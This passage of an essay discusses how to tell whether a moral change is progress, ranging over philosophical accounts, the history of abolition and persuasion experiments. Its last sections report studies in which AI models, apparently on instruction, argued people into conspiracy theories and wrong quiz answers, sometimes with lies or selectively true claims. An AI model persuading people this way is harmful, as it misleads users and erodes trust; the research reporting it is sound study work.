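Perhaps people could judge their changes of mind better if they had more information and more time. Philosophers often imagine an ideal person who knows everything relevant and never reasons badly, but nobody can consult such a person. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a standard that researchers could approximate. On this standard, people are in semi-ideal conditions for a question or choice if someone has presented them with all the available relevant information and they have had enough time to deliberate, given its difficulty. Information counts as available if humanity as a whole has access to it, for example on the public internet.

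Semi-ideal conditions fall short of the philosophers' ideal. People in them may lack relevant facts that nobody has made public, and they may draw the wrong conclusions from the records they see. They may also reason badly, and their time is limited.

On Tarsney's definition, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices. Suppose Priya is 30% confident that farming pigs is wrong and would settle on 60% in semi-ideal conditions. A chatbot that moves her to 50% hasn't deceived her, because she is now closer to 60%. One that moves her to 20% or 95% has deceived her, because she started 30 points from 60% and is now 40 or 35 points from it.

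Tarsney proposed these definitions as a strict standard for AI systems. Because the intentions of such systems are hard to establish, the definitions concern only the effect on the listener. A chatbot may be so trustworthy that Priya takes its word without deliberating, and Tarsney sees no harm in this if it leads her to beliefs she would endorse on informed reflection. Developers and regulators can also apply the standard without deciding which moral views are correct.

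Tarsney admits that testing AI systems in this way at scale is not remotely realistic, since evaluating even one model would take thousands of hours of human work. The chatbot may also have changed Priya's standards, in which case she would still judge by the changed standards after her time in the library. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving the same information and time to similar people who had never used the chatbot. But informed people with plenty of time can still be wrong. A well-read ancient Athenian with a free month might have gone on endorsing slavery. A moral view's closeness to what people would conclude in semi-ideal conditions is evidence of its truth only if those conditions tend to lead people towards the truth.

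### Staying in charge of the change

Nora Ammann, a researcher who has written about how AI systems could alter people's values, judges whether a change of values is legitimate by how it came about, regardless of the merits of the new values. Ammann suggests self-determination as the criterion, meaning how far people direct the process themselves and can still slow, stop or redirect it.

Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he finds out what it is. He could have given up at any time. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches more and more jazz videos because a recommendation system keeps offering them, and ends up obsessed. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, while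 Finley's is somewhere in between. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point, not a complete account of legitimacy.

The private chatbot about farming is also an awkward case. Unlike Elsa, its users can end the conversation whenever they like, but they can hardly correct its course if they don't know where the operator wants it to go.

Self-determination can also exclude changes that seem sound. A driver who takes a wrong turn and ends up behind a slaughterhouse did not choose what she saw and can't unsee it, but it may teach her something. Ammann accepts that the criterion would sometimes rule out good changes, including one that made everybody peaceful at the press of a button. A more serious problem for the process test is that the criterion lets in changes that provide no evidence. A man who picks all his own reading, and always picks authors he expects to agree with, is in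 control throughout, but his growing certainty is very little evidence that he is right.

Some values are also hard to judge in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that people can't properly imagine until they have had them, and that may change what they care about. Her examples include having a child and, hypothetically, becoming a vampire. The vampires all say that it's wonderful, but they are judging by the values they have as vampires. Someone deciding whether to spend a year looking after rescued pigs faces a milder version of this problem. She doesn't know beforehand what she would come to value about them, and she will later judge the year by the values it gave her.

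Ammann's reply draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that people can act on "proleptic" reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of a value they hope to understand better. Daniel's suspicion that there was something of value in jazz is an example. Such reasons explain how someone can reasonably pursue a value before fully appreciating it. But they don't reliably separate good changes from bad ones, because Elsa may have had a similar suspicion when she went to her first meeting.

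### Who decides what counts as ideal?

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) examines the theory that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. On this theory, things are valuable because the right kind of reflection would lead the person to value them, so reflection doesn't discover an independent truth about value. It therefore matters a great deal which kind of reflection is right.

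Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who might call it brainwashing beforehand would call it a revelation after reading it. Someone who wants to know what they would value after ideal reflection has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading this novel.

Giving people full information may not help, partly because it would make them unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself who knows everything and has a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of tiny machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. The ordinary Joe cannot tell whether he is listening to a wiser version of himself or to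 an alien.

Facts alone also don't settle how much weight to give a strong intuition that conflicts with an elegant theory, or why people should trust what they think in a calm mood over what they think in a passionate one. People could rely on their present opinions about how to reflect, but those opinions may conflict or be mistaken. Using the opinions they would have after ideal reflection is circular. It also makes the test much too easy to pass, because anyone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could presumably make that person approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't end the problem, because if ten copies of someone should think for a thousand years before deciding, it is hard to say why a hundred copies shouldn't think for longer.

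Carlsmith thinks people may have to tolerate some of this vagueness. Idealised versions of the same person might disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing that would still be a mistake. In harder cases, Carlsmith suggests treating these imagined selves as advisers and taking responsibility for choosing which of them to trust. That seems sensible for someone deciding how to live, but it is less useful to an observer looking for evidence of progress, because meeting a standard you chose yourself doesn't show that the standard was a good one.

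### The same essays in a different order

Carlsmith also worries that people might end up with different values depending on the order in which they learn things. Order made no difference in the earlier model with twenty considerations, because doubling and halving the odds gives the same result in any sequence. But accepting one moral argument can change how much weight the next one seems to deserve.

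Suppose twin sisters, Hanna and Greta, start at even odds on whether farming animals is wrong and read the same six essays. Three are about what pigs and hens can feel. The other three defend farming on the grounds that duties exist only between those who can make and keep agreements. At full weight, each essay multiplies or divides the odds by four, so the six should cancel out. But once a sister leans one way, an essay on the other side changes her odds only by a factor of two.

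Hanna reads about the animals first and concludes that suffering is what matters, so the essays about agreements then seem mostly irrelevant to her. Greta reads about agreements first, and by the time she gets to the hens, she thinks their suffering is sad but creates few duties.

| | Hanna's odds that farming is wrong | Greta's odds that farming is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
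| After three essays | 64 to 1 | 1 to 64 |
| After all six | 8 to 1, or 89% | 1 to 8, or 11% |

Each sister then reconsiders all six essays by the standards she now accepts. Hanna gives the three animal essays full weight, which multiplies her original odds by 64, and the others reduced weight, which divides the result by eight. She gets 8 to 1 again. Greta's review confirms her conclusion in the same way. Further reflection of this kind will never make them agree.

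Both sisters have seen the arguments on each side, taken as much time as they wanted and been free to stop. Neither feels alienated from her view when she recalls how she reached it. If the six essays contain all the available information, both sisters are in semi-ideal conditions, and Tarsney's definition gives no single answer about an undecided cousin. A chatbot that moved her to 89% would lead her towards the view she would endorse if she read about animals first, but away from the view she would endorse if she read the essays in the reverse order.

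Suppose the sisters compare notes and discover that a coin toss decided who read what first. This ought to trouble them, because each can say she was lucky to start with the better essays. If moral truths are independent of anyone's attitudes, reflection has led at least one sister to a confident mistake. On the theory that Carlsmith examines, each might be right by her own standards, but then it would be odd to call a switch from one view to the other progress.

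An observer who knows about the coin learns nothing about farming from Hanna's conclusion, since she had an even chance of reaching it whether or not farming is wrong. If every school in the country assigned the animal essays first, everyone would agree with Hanna and endorse the view on reflection, but their agreement would be no better evidence than hers. A persuader could therefore produce this agreement by choosing the order of the essays, without hiding any arguments.

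The factor of two is invented, and real people may discount opposing arguments much less than the twins do. Researchers could test this by giving many people the same arguments in random orders, telling them about the randomisation, and waiting to see what views they settle on. If most of them reached the same view, the order clearly had not determined it, although they might still share a bias that no reordering would remove. If their views depended on what they had read first, their sincere endorsement would be very weak evidence that they were right.

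## Would past moral progress have passed the test?

Unlike Hanna and Greta, who read all six essays, many of the people in Britain who turned against the slave trade around 1790 did so after seeing a picture, hearing a sermon, signing a petition their neighbours had signed, or giving up sugar when their hosts did. Suppose a moral change is evidence of progress only when people weighed good reasons, knew who was trying to influence them, and felt no pull from pity, fashion or shame. Britain's turn against the slave trade would then probably fail the test.

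People today have plenty of other evidence that slavery was wrong. But an observer in 1792 who was unsure about slavery would have had to conclude, applying this test, that the petitions were no evidence either way. A test that discards the best-known cases of progress will presumably also discard good changes happening now, which are the ones people might want to use it on.

### How abolitionists changed minds

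Zhou describes a study of American abolition by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that black abolitionists corrected a prejudice that white abolitionists shared with slaveholders. White abolitionists wrote at length about hunger and whipping, harms that animals can suffer too. They wrote much less about slaves' lack of schooling, legal rights and power to protect their families. This left them with a weak answer to the slaveholders' main excuse, that freed slaves couldn't look after themselves. Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery, hid in a tiny attic for almost seven years to avoid her master's sexual advances. She preferred this to slavery, although nobody had ever whipped or overworked her. Frederick Douglass, who also escaped, wrote that the worst effect of beatings and deprivation was to stop people from aspiring to freedom. Readers of Jacobs and Douglass learned reasons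 that earlier pamphlets had left out, so this part of the campaign does well even on the strictest reading of the first criterion.

Running away was also a kind of testimony against slavery. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to become slaves. This would have been very surprising if the slaveholders had been right, so it was strong evidence against them, even without a stated argument. Some people still explained it away, including Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician who classified running away as a mental illness in 1851.

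The plan of the *Brookes*, a Liverpool slave ship, appeared in Plymouth in 1788 and in a fuller London version in 1789. It shows the decks from above, with hundreds of people lying shoulder to shoulder, roughly as many as a new law allowed the ship to carry. On an earlier voyage, the ship had carried more than 600. Slave traders told officials that the captives sang and danced, and slept in rooms scented with frankincense. A drawing could have made that story look convincing too, but anyone could measure the ship to check how much room there was.

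William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, described "so much misery condensed in so little room" in a 1789 speech excerpted by the Atlas Society. He allowed that the Liverpool merchants were humane men, but believed the size of the trade distracted them from individual cases, so that they thought in generalities and felt less. If he was right, the plan gave people a picture that helped them take in a fact they had failed to grasp from the numbers.

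Josiah Wedgwood's medallion of 1787 is a harder case. It shows a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?", and fashionable people wore it on bracelets and in their hair. The motto points to a good reason but contains no new information, and a similar medallion could make a bad cause fashionable. The kneeling pose may even have encouraged the prejudice Anderson describes, by presenting slaves as people to pity rather than respect.

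The campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar in the boycott of the early 1790s. A guest who refuses sugar can explain why if her hostess asks, but otherwise she may just make the hostess uncomfortable. In Anderson's account of similar protests in America, people had gone along with slavery partly because they expected everyone else to. When petitions and boycotts showed how many others objected, people who had privately disapproved dared to say so. The protests gave people accurate information about their neighbours rather than about slavery. As in Goldman's guru example, an observer counting the signatures should ask how many signers had formed their own opinion.

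Sermons are even harder to count as rational persuasion. Gilman (2013) studied the sermons, hymns and prayers of Wilberforce, the hymn writer John Newton and the pastor Charles Simeon, and found that they centred on the doctrine of the Atonement, that Christ's death reconciles sinners with God. A secular observer who counted only good reasons would have to ignore most of this. Preachers in America also praised slavery from the pulpit. Newton had worked in the slave trade. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious at the time and had no scruples about it. He looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade.

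### Protest as a way of finding out

Anderson thinks that abolition passes a process test, though not one that requires everyone to be polite. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson 2023) argues that when a society changes its norms through learning, that is reason to believe the change is progress. A society can learn by reducing biases and by "experiments in living", in which people try out different rules and see whether they can live with them.

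Power is one of the biases. In her interview, Anderson says that powerful people tend to assume that an arrangement that suits them is acceptable to everyone, and that they can ignore criticism as long as life goes on as usual. Others therefore have to disrupt the lives of the powerful with strikes, boycotts and refusals. She also holds that right and wrong depend on principles that everyone could will together. On this theory, a slave's escape puts pressure on the owner and is also evidence that slavery isn't an arrangement everyone could accept. She compares such methods to placebo-controlled trials, which make results more reliable without guaranteeing that they are true.

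However, slaveholders refused to accept abolition too, and fought a war over it. White southerners later organised mass resistance to integrated schools. Counting refusals can't distinguish these cases from the sugar boycott, so someone has to decide which refusals are reasonable, and that involves settling much of the moral question first. The theory also has trouble with the farming example, because pigs can resist confinement but can't organise a petition. People would have to learn about the ethics of farming them in some other way.

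### When honour does the work

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that honour ended several bad practices. According to The New York Review of Books, he stresses that people had long made moral arguments against duelling, foot-binding and slavery without changing behaviour. Duelling in England collapsed once it began to look ridiculous, partly because tradesmen had taken it up. Chinese reformers complained that foreigners laughed at their country for binding women's feet. In Britain, Appiah thinks, working people turned against slavery partly because it insulted the dignity of labour.

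However, honour is a poor guide to what is right. Heng (2024), in *Moral change*, notes Appiah's own example of Pakistan, where honour is part of why some people still see the killing of women as legitimate. The fact that a custom came to seem dishonourable is therefore weak evidence that it was wrong.

But these cases are partly about behaviour, whereas the process test is about beliefs. Chinese parents could see that foot-binding hurt their daughters, but a family that stopped on its own risked having a daughter nobody would marry. Reformers set up societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, which made it much safer to stop. Some of these families may have thought for years that the custom was cruel. If so, an observer would learn more from how they came to believe that than from how suddenly they stopped.

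This reply doesn't work for every case. Some people probably came to think duelling or foot-binding was wrong only because it had become embarrassing, and their change of mind is weak evidence. It is also hard to tell how many such people there were. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubts that any single cause explains events this large.

### Can a picture or a story give a reason?

It may be a mistake to assume that people learn about morality mainly from arguments. Cora Diamond's essay "Anything but Argument?" (1982) replied to Onora O'Neill's criticism of a book about animals. O'Neill thought the book needed more argument to convince readers who didn't already sympathize with animals. Diamond answered that this standard would also count against Dickens, who enlarged his readers' moral imagination by making them attend to how the world looks to a child. Somebody who has never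 been interested in a pig may follow every step of an argument about pigs and still miss the point. Miguens (2011), in *Para além dos argumentos*, connects the essay to Diamond's broader complaint that most analytic philosophers treat ethics as a matter of decisions and arguments about what it is rational to do.

Richard Rorty went further in a 1993 lecture. According to Fernandes, in *Richard Rorty On Rights*, he argued that nobody can justify human rights, that reason is useless for promoting them, and that people who care about them should concentrate on sentimental education. This means telling stories that help people see strangers as "one of us". In a passage quoted in Eurozine's *Rorty and the democratic power of the novel*, he assigns this task to journalists, comic books, docudramas and especially novels. The published lecture, *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality*, opens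 with atrocities by Serbs against Muslims whom they no longer regarded as human. People who think this way might happily agree that all humans have rights, because they don't count their victims as human.

Rorty was willing to call sentimental education a way of manipulating people's feelings. He didn't think it brought them closer to a moral truth, so he didn't need the process test. But sentimental education also works for other causes, which matters to anyone who wants evidence that a moral change is progress. *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), a film that glorified the Ku Klux Klan, gave many white Americans a powerful sense of who "we" were.

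Defenders of the first criterion can reply that pictures and stories often contain reasons. Galley counts showing someone pictures of suffering farm animals as rational persuasion, as long as both people understand why they are looking at them. Kelters (2022), in *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, explains more fully when such influence is acceptable. In Kelters's example, Annie and Bernard each give a tenth of their income to charity and believe, for the same reasons, that they should give a fifth. Annie watches accurate news reports about the people her money would help. Bernard joins a charismatic crowd chanting "yay charity!" Both start giving a fifth, and their new habits are equally durable.

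Kelters expects most people to feel that something about Bernard's method is slightly worse, and proposes a "rationalizability requirement" to explain why. On this requirement, it is better, other things being equal, for people's moral dispositions to change because they have perceived a reason that favours the change. A photograph, a song or a novel can convey the reason, and it can work by arousing their emotions, but the reason itself has to move them.

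The same distinction applies to slavery. Kelters imagines one Huckleberry Finn who helps Jim escape because he sees how Jim suffers, and another who arrives late at an abolitionist revival, misses the speeches and is carried away by the chant of "Down with slavery!" The second Huck's change of heart is worse in one respect, but Kelters would still welcome it, because other things, such as getting Jim to safety, can matter more than the requirement.

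By this standard, the plan of the *Brookes* does well and the medallion rather less well. *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's antislavery novel of 1852, does well if it was accurate. Kelters observes that its critics and defenders argued largely about its accuracy, as though they agreed that people shouldn't be moved by a false picture of slavery. Southern writers answered with novels about contented slaves. Since a novelist can invent a kind master as easily as a cruel one, readers' tears were weak evidence by themselves of what slavery was like. Stowe gave readers better evidence in 1853, when she published a collection of documents to support her story.

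Kelters isn't proposing a test of evidence, though, because Annie and Bernard already agree about what they should do and differ only in how they get themselves to do it. The requirement also doesn't guarantee good results. Kelters admits that Annie could make herself a racist by watching only true but negative stories about one race, which would be as selective as the newspaper columnist's choice of five considerations.

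### Did slavery end because it was unjust?

If slavery ended partly because it was unjust, its end might be evidence of progress even though hymns and bracelets helped persuade people. The philosopher Joshua Cohen argued for such an explanation in *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997). Blake (2012) sets out the reasoning in a review of Cohen's *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*. Slavery was unjust because it went against the well-being, autonomy and dignity of slaves. For the same reasons, slaves resisted it, at considerable cost to their owners, and other people came to oppose it on moral grounds. This resistance and opposition weakened slavery, so its injustice helps explain why it ended.

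A sceptic can agree with nearly all of this but explain the end of slavery without citing its injustice. On the sceptic's account, slavery ended because slaves wanted to be free, some other people had their own reasons to help them, and in America the Union army won the war. Zhou adds that if northern capitalists opposed slavery partly because they wanted cheap wage workers, their moral views would look much less trustworthy. More generally, Leiter (2007) argues in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations* that there is no reason to think moral facts belong in the best causal explanation of what people experience.

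Interests can also explain why slavery lasted. Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* describes how some early Protestants rejected slavery on religious grounds and planned colonies with free workers. But the Dutch and British then took over slave economies from the Spanish and Portuguese. European workers demanded tolerable conditions and often died of tropical diseases, and traders were ready to sell the colonists African slaves instead.

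The historian Christopher Brown doubts that abolition was bound to happen. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, people questioned slavery in many societies, but no moral campaign against it lasted and succeeded before the British one in the eighteenth century. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the timing of the British movement to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath.

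The process test doesn't require abolition to have been inevitable. Suppose that in any given century a campaign against a wrongful institution has a 2% chance of success, and a campaign against a harmless one has a 0.5% chance. Success is rare in both cases, but it is still evidence that the institution was wrongful, with a likelihood ratio of 4. The test also doesn't require showing that injustice is itself a cause. An observer can ask whether slavery would have been as likely to end if the facts that made it wrong had been different. If slaves had been content, far fewer would have run away, and Jacobs would have had no reason to hide in an attic for seven years.

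This argument assumes that the suffering and resistance of slaves bear on whether slavery was wrong. Nearly everyone now accepts that, but some defenders of slavery could have admitted that slaves suffered and denied that it mattered. The argument is also less useful where the victims have no power to resist, as with caged hens, whose misery hardly threatens the egg industry even if it is as bad as campaigners say.

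Blake also objects that an institution's injustice may be almost no guide to how long it will last, because people are good at persuading themselves that it is just. His example is economic inequality in America, which he considers unjust but which many poorer voters support. His other objection is that slavery ended less completely than the word "abolition" suggests. After federal troops left the South, Jim Crow segregation brought back many of the features that had made slavery repugnant. An observer in 1900 would have been badly mistaken to take abolition as proof that white Americans had accepted equality.

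### Arguments and stories in experiments

Researchers can't test whether moral views in the 1790s would have changed without hymns, but they can test what changes people's moral views today. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied deep canvassing, in which campaigners have long, non-judgemental conversations with voters at their doors. Canvassers in Miami talked with some of the study's 501 voters for about ten minutes about transgender people, and asked them to remember a time when others had judged them for being different. They talked with the other voters about recycling. Voters in the first group became about ten points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale, and the effect lasted for at least three months. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after hearing counterarguments.

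Kalla and Broockman followed this in 2020 with three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. Adding an exchange of personal stories to the same conversations made voters less hostile for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, or enough to move someone in the middle of a hundred people up about three places. In later work, they found the most consistent support for one part of the method, hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group.

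Such a story can give a voter a reason, for instance by describing an immigrant who is afraid to call the police. But the experiments don't show whether stories lead people towards better views. The canvassers didn't try to make voters more hostile with equally good stories about crimes by immigrants. If that had worked just as well, an observer could learn nothing about immigration from the fact that a voter changed their mind.

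Arguments have done better in some experiments on charity. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Matthew Lindauer and colleagues (2020) gave some people an argument based on Peter Singer's claim that failing to help distant people in need is like walking past a child drowning in a pond. Others saw a picture of a single child in need. Both appeals increased donations, neither worked significantly better than the other, and combining them didn't significantly increase donations further. But Eric Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May later got mixed or null results from arguments in four experiments. People who read a story about a child helped by donations gave about $1 more out of a possible $10 than people who read a neutral text.

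Argument has succeeded most clearly in classes on eating meat. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer divided 1,143 university students into two groups. One read a philosophical article on the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for fifty minutes, and the other did the same with an article on charitable giving. Students could also watch a related video. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29% of the other group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other.

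The same researchers then taught the topic to another 730 students and showed half of them footage from factory farms. Agreement rose from 37% to 54%, and the footage made no detectable difference. This study had no untaught comparison group, so it is weaker evidence that the class caused the change. But together the two studies suggest that an argument can change behaviour when people have an hour to think about it.

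Classroom persuasion would probably do better than doorstep persuasion on a strict process test. But the students read an article chosen by their teachers, and the researchers didn't give a third group an equally good defence of eating meat. Such a defence might have led just as many students to buy burgers. People are also unlikely to sit through a seminar on every moral question, so few moral changes will pass a test that requires one.

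### Judging a belief by its later life

August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure anyway, because they tested it afterwards. Philosophers could repair the process test similarly, by focusing more on how people sustain and defend a moral view than on how it first spread. This would also keep people from the genetic fallacy of rejecting abolition because Wedgwood's bracelets helped spread it.

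Suppose a persuader gets a country to adopt a view with probability 0.9, whether the view is right or wrong. The country then debates the view openly for thirty years, during which right views survive with probability 0.8 and wrong ones with probability 0.2. The public will adopt and keep a right view with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a wrong one with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The ratio is 4, so an observer who first thought the view equally likely to be right or wrong should be 80% confident in it if it survives. The persuasion doesn't strengthen or weaken this evidence, because it works equally well for right and wrong views.

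The belief that slavery is wrong does well on the repaired test. People have had more than 150 years since American abolition to compare the defences of slavery with former slaves' testimony and plantation records, and this evidence strongly contradicts the defences.

The repair makes the test slower, however. An observer in 1792 would have had to wait for a result until about 1822, when slavery was still legal in most of the British Empire. People deciding whether to join a boycott or ban a farming method can't wait that long, and they most need to know whether a change of opinion is trustworthy.

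Observers also can't easily tell whether a view has survived because people tested it or because they stopped testing it. Few people today have ever had to defend the wrongness of slavery against a competent opponent, and anyone who argued for slavery would soon be shunned. Suppose that schools, laws and disapproval protect whatever view has won, so that right views survive with probability 0.95 and wrong ones with probability 0.9. The ratio of a right view's chance of being adopted and surviving to a wrong view's then falls to about 1.06. The more completely a moral change succeeds, the less an observer may learn from continued agreement with it. Asking people for their reasons may not help much, since participants in the choice-blindness experiments readily defended answers they had never given.

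Finally, the repair removes much of what made the test attractive. A campaign of fear and shame against animal farming would no longer count against the new view if thirty years of good debate followed. The campaign might also affect the debate meant to check it. If it drove every sheep farmer out of business in the first five years, there might be nobody left who knew enough about sheep farming to defend it.

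## Do AI persuaders move people more easily towards the truth?

Judging a moral view by how it survives thirty years of debate helps only if right views tend to do better in debate than wrong ones. The blogger Scott Alexander expressed this hope in his 2017 essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, where he called argument an asymmetric weapon because it is stronger in the hands of people who are right, whereas force and rhetoric work for anyone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) cite John Stuart Mill for a similar hope and suggest it might be justified because people who defend a false claim may be more likely to contradict themselves or to rely on bad reasoning that their listeners can catch.

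Researchers can test this by having the same speaker argue for the right answer with some people and the wrong answer with others, on questions with known answers. The speaker's truth advantage is how much more they move people when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. Chatbots make these experiments much easier to run because they will usually argue for whichever side the researchers choose.

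### Conspiracy theories, for and against

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. Most of these theories were presumably false, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the truth.

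The first experiment used a version of the model without its safety training, and the instructions allowed it to lie. The second gave similar instructions to the ordinary model. In the third, the ordinary model had to persuade people using only accurate claims.

| Version of GPT-4o | Average fall in belief when it argued against | Average rise in belief when it argued for |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety training, lying allowed | 12.1 points | 13.7 points |
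| Ordinary model, lying allowed | 12.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Ordinary model, accurate claims only | 11.2 points | 4.8 points |

In the first two experiments, the differences between the columns were small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards evidently did little to stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, one person's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% by the end of the conversation. People also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

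Large shifts in belief were more common towards the truth, a difference that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. A shift that large is therefore evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2, that the belief moved towards the truth. Costello and colleagues found this pattern only when they looked through the results afterwards, so it needs confirming.

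Requiring accuracy made a much bigger difference. When the model was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it didn't really try in about 15% of conversations. These conversations lowered belief in the theory by about 14 points. In many of them, the model started by defending the theory, then turned against it as it listed accurate facts. Even when it did try, it was about two thirds less effective than the ordinary model without the requirement. Its arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before.

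The model still persuaded people in the wrong direction to some extent, because it could tell the truth selectively. An automated fact-checker gave its claims for the theories an average accuracy of 90 out of 100, and its claims against them 91. Someone who checked each sentence separately could hardly have told which side was misleading people. The accuracy requirement also depends on whoever writes the instructions, and the operator of the private chatbot in the farming example would have no reason to include it.

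After an AI argued for a conspiracy theory, participants rated their belief again and then learned that the AI might have misled them. They then talked to another chatbot, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim in detail. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 17.7 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

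So people can recover from being misled, at least when someone tells them straight away that it happened. But the researchers already had a good idea of which side was wrong, and they didn't test whether a dishonest "correction" would work equally well on people whom the chatbot had rightly talked out of a theory. It might well have, since the model could raise and lower belief about equally.

### More claims and less accuracy

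False claims may spread so well because people respond to the amount of evidence they hear and have no time to check it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In each persuasive conversation, a model argued for a position, following one of eight instructions about how to persuade. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

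The plain instruction did better than two methods that psychologists favour: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and a chatbot's imitation of deep canvassing. The researchers estimate that the number of checkable claims a model made explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the conditions they tested. Each additional claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points.

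People seemed to respond more to evidence than to psychological technique, which might be encouraging for the process test, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the conditions that the researchers identified as most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged fewer than six claims, and 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive versions therefore made six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

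The inaccurate claims may not have been what made these models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. They also found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. Perhaps the models made more mistakes when they had to produce more facts. That would be less sinister than deliberate lying, but it would still suggest that listeners responded to the quantity of apparent evidence without noticing how much of it was wrong.

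The experiment can't show whether better political positions had an advantage, because the researchers had no list of which positions were right. They would have needed questions with known answers to test that.

### Quizzes with known answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer, and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

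The truth had an advantage, even though accuracy fell by 15.1 points when Claude argued for falsehood and rose by only 12.2 when it argued for the truth. People who took the quiz alone got about 70 out of 100 answers right, so there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Compared with that baseline, Claude corrected about 12 of the 30 wrong answers, or two in five, when it argued for the truth, and spoiled about 15 of the 70 right ones, or roughly one in five, when it argued for falsehood.

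An observer who didn't know the answers could still learn something from people who agreed with Claude. People followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. These agreement rates are reported separately from accuracy, and the two sets of figures don't match exactly. The answers of people who took the quiz alone were better evidence, at 70.2% right and 29.8% wrong, a ratio of about 2.4. Rejections of Claude's answer were the strongest evidence. People rejected it 54.3% of the time when it was wrong and 11.4% when it was right, a ratio of about 4.8 in favour of the other answer. If moral opinion worked the same way, an observer should pay particular attention to people who have heard a skilled persuader and remain unconvinced.

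Jones and colleagues studied whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In their first three experiments, students answered 30 hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. For some students, the adviser argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. Some students found out the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

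In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser now tried to convince every student of the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded.

| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students received feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

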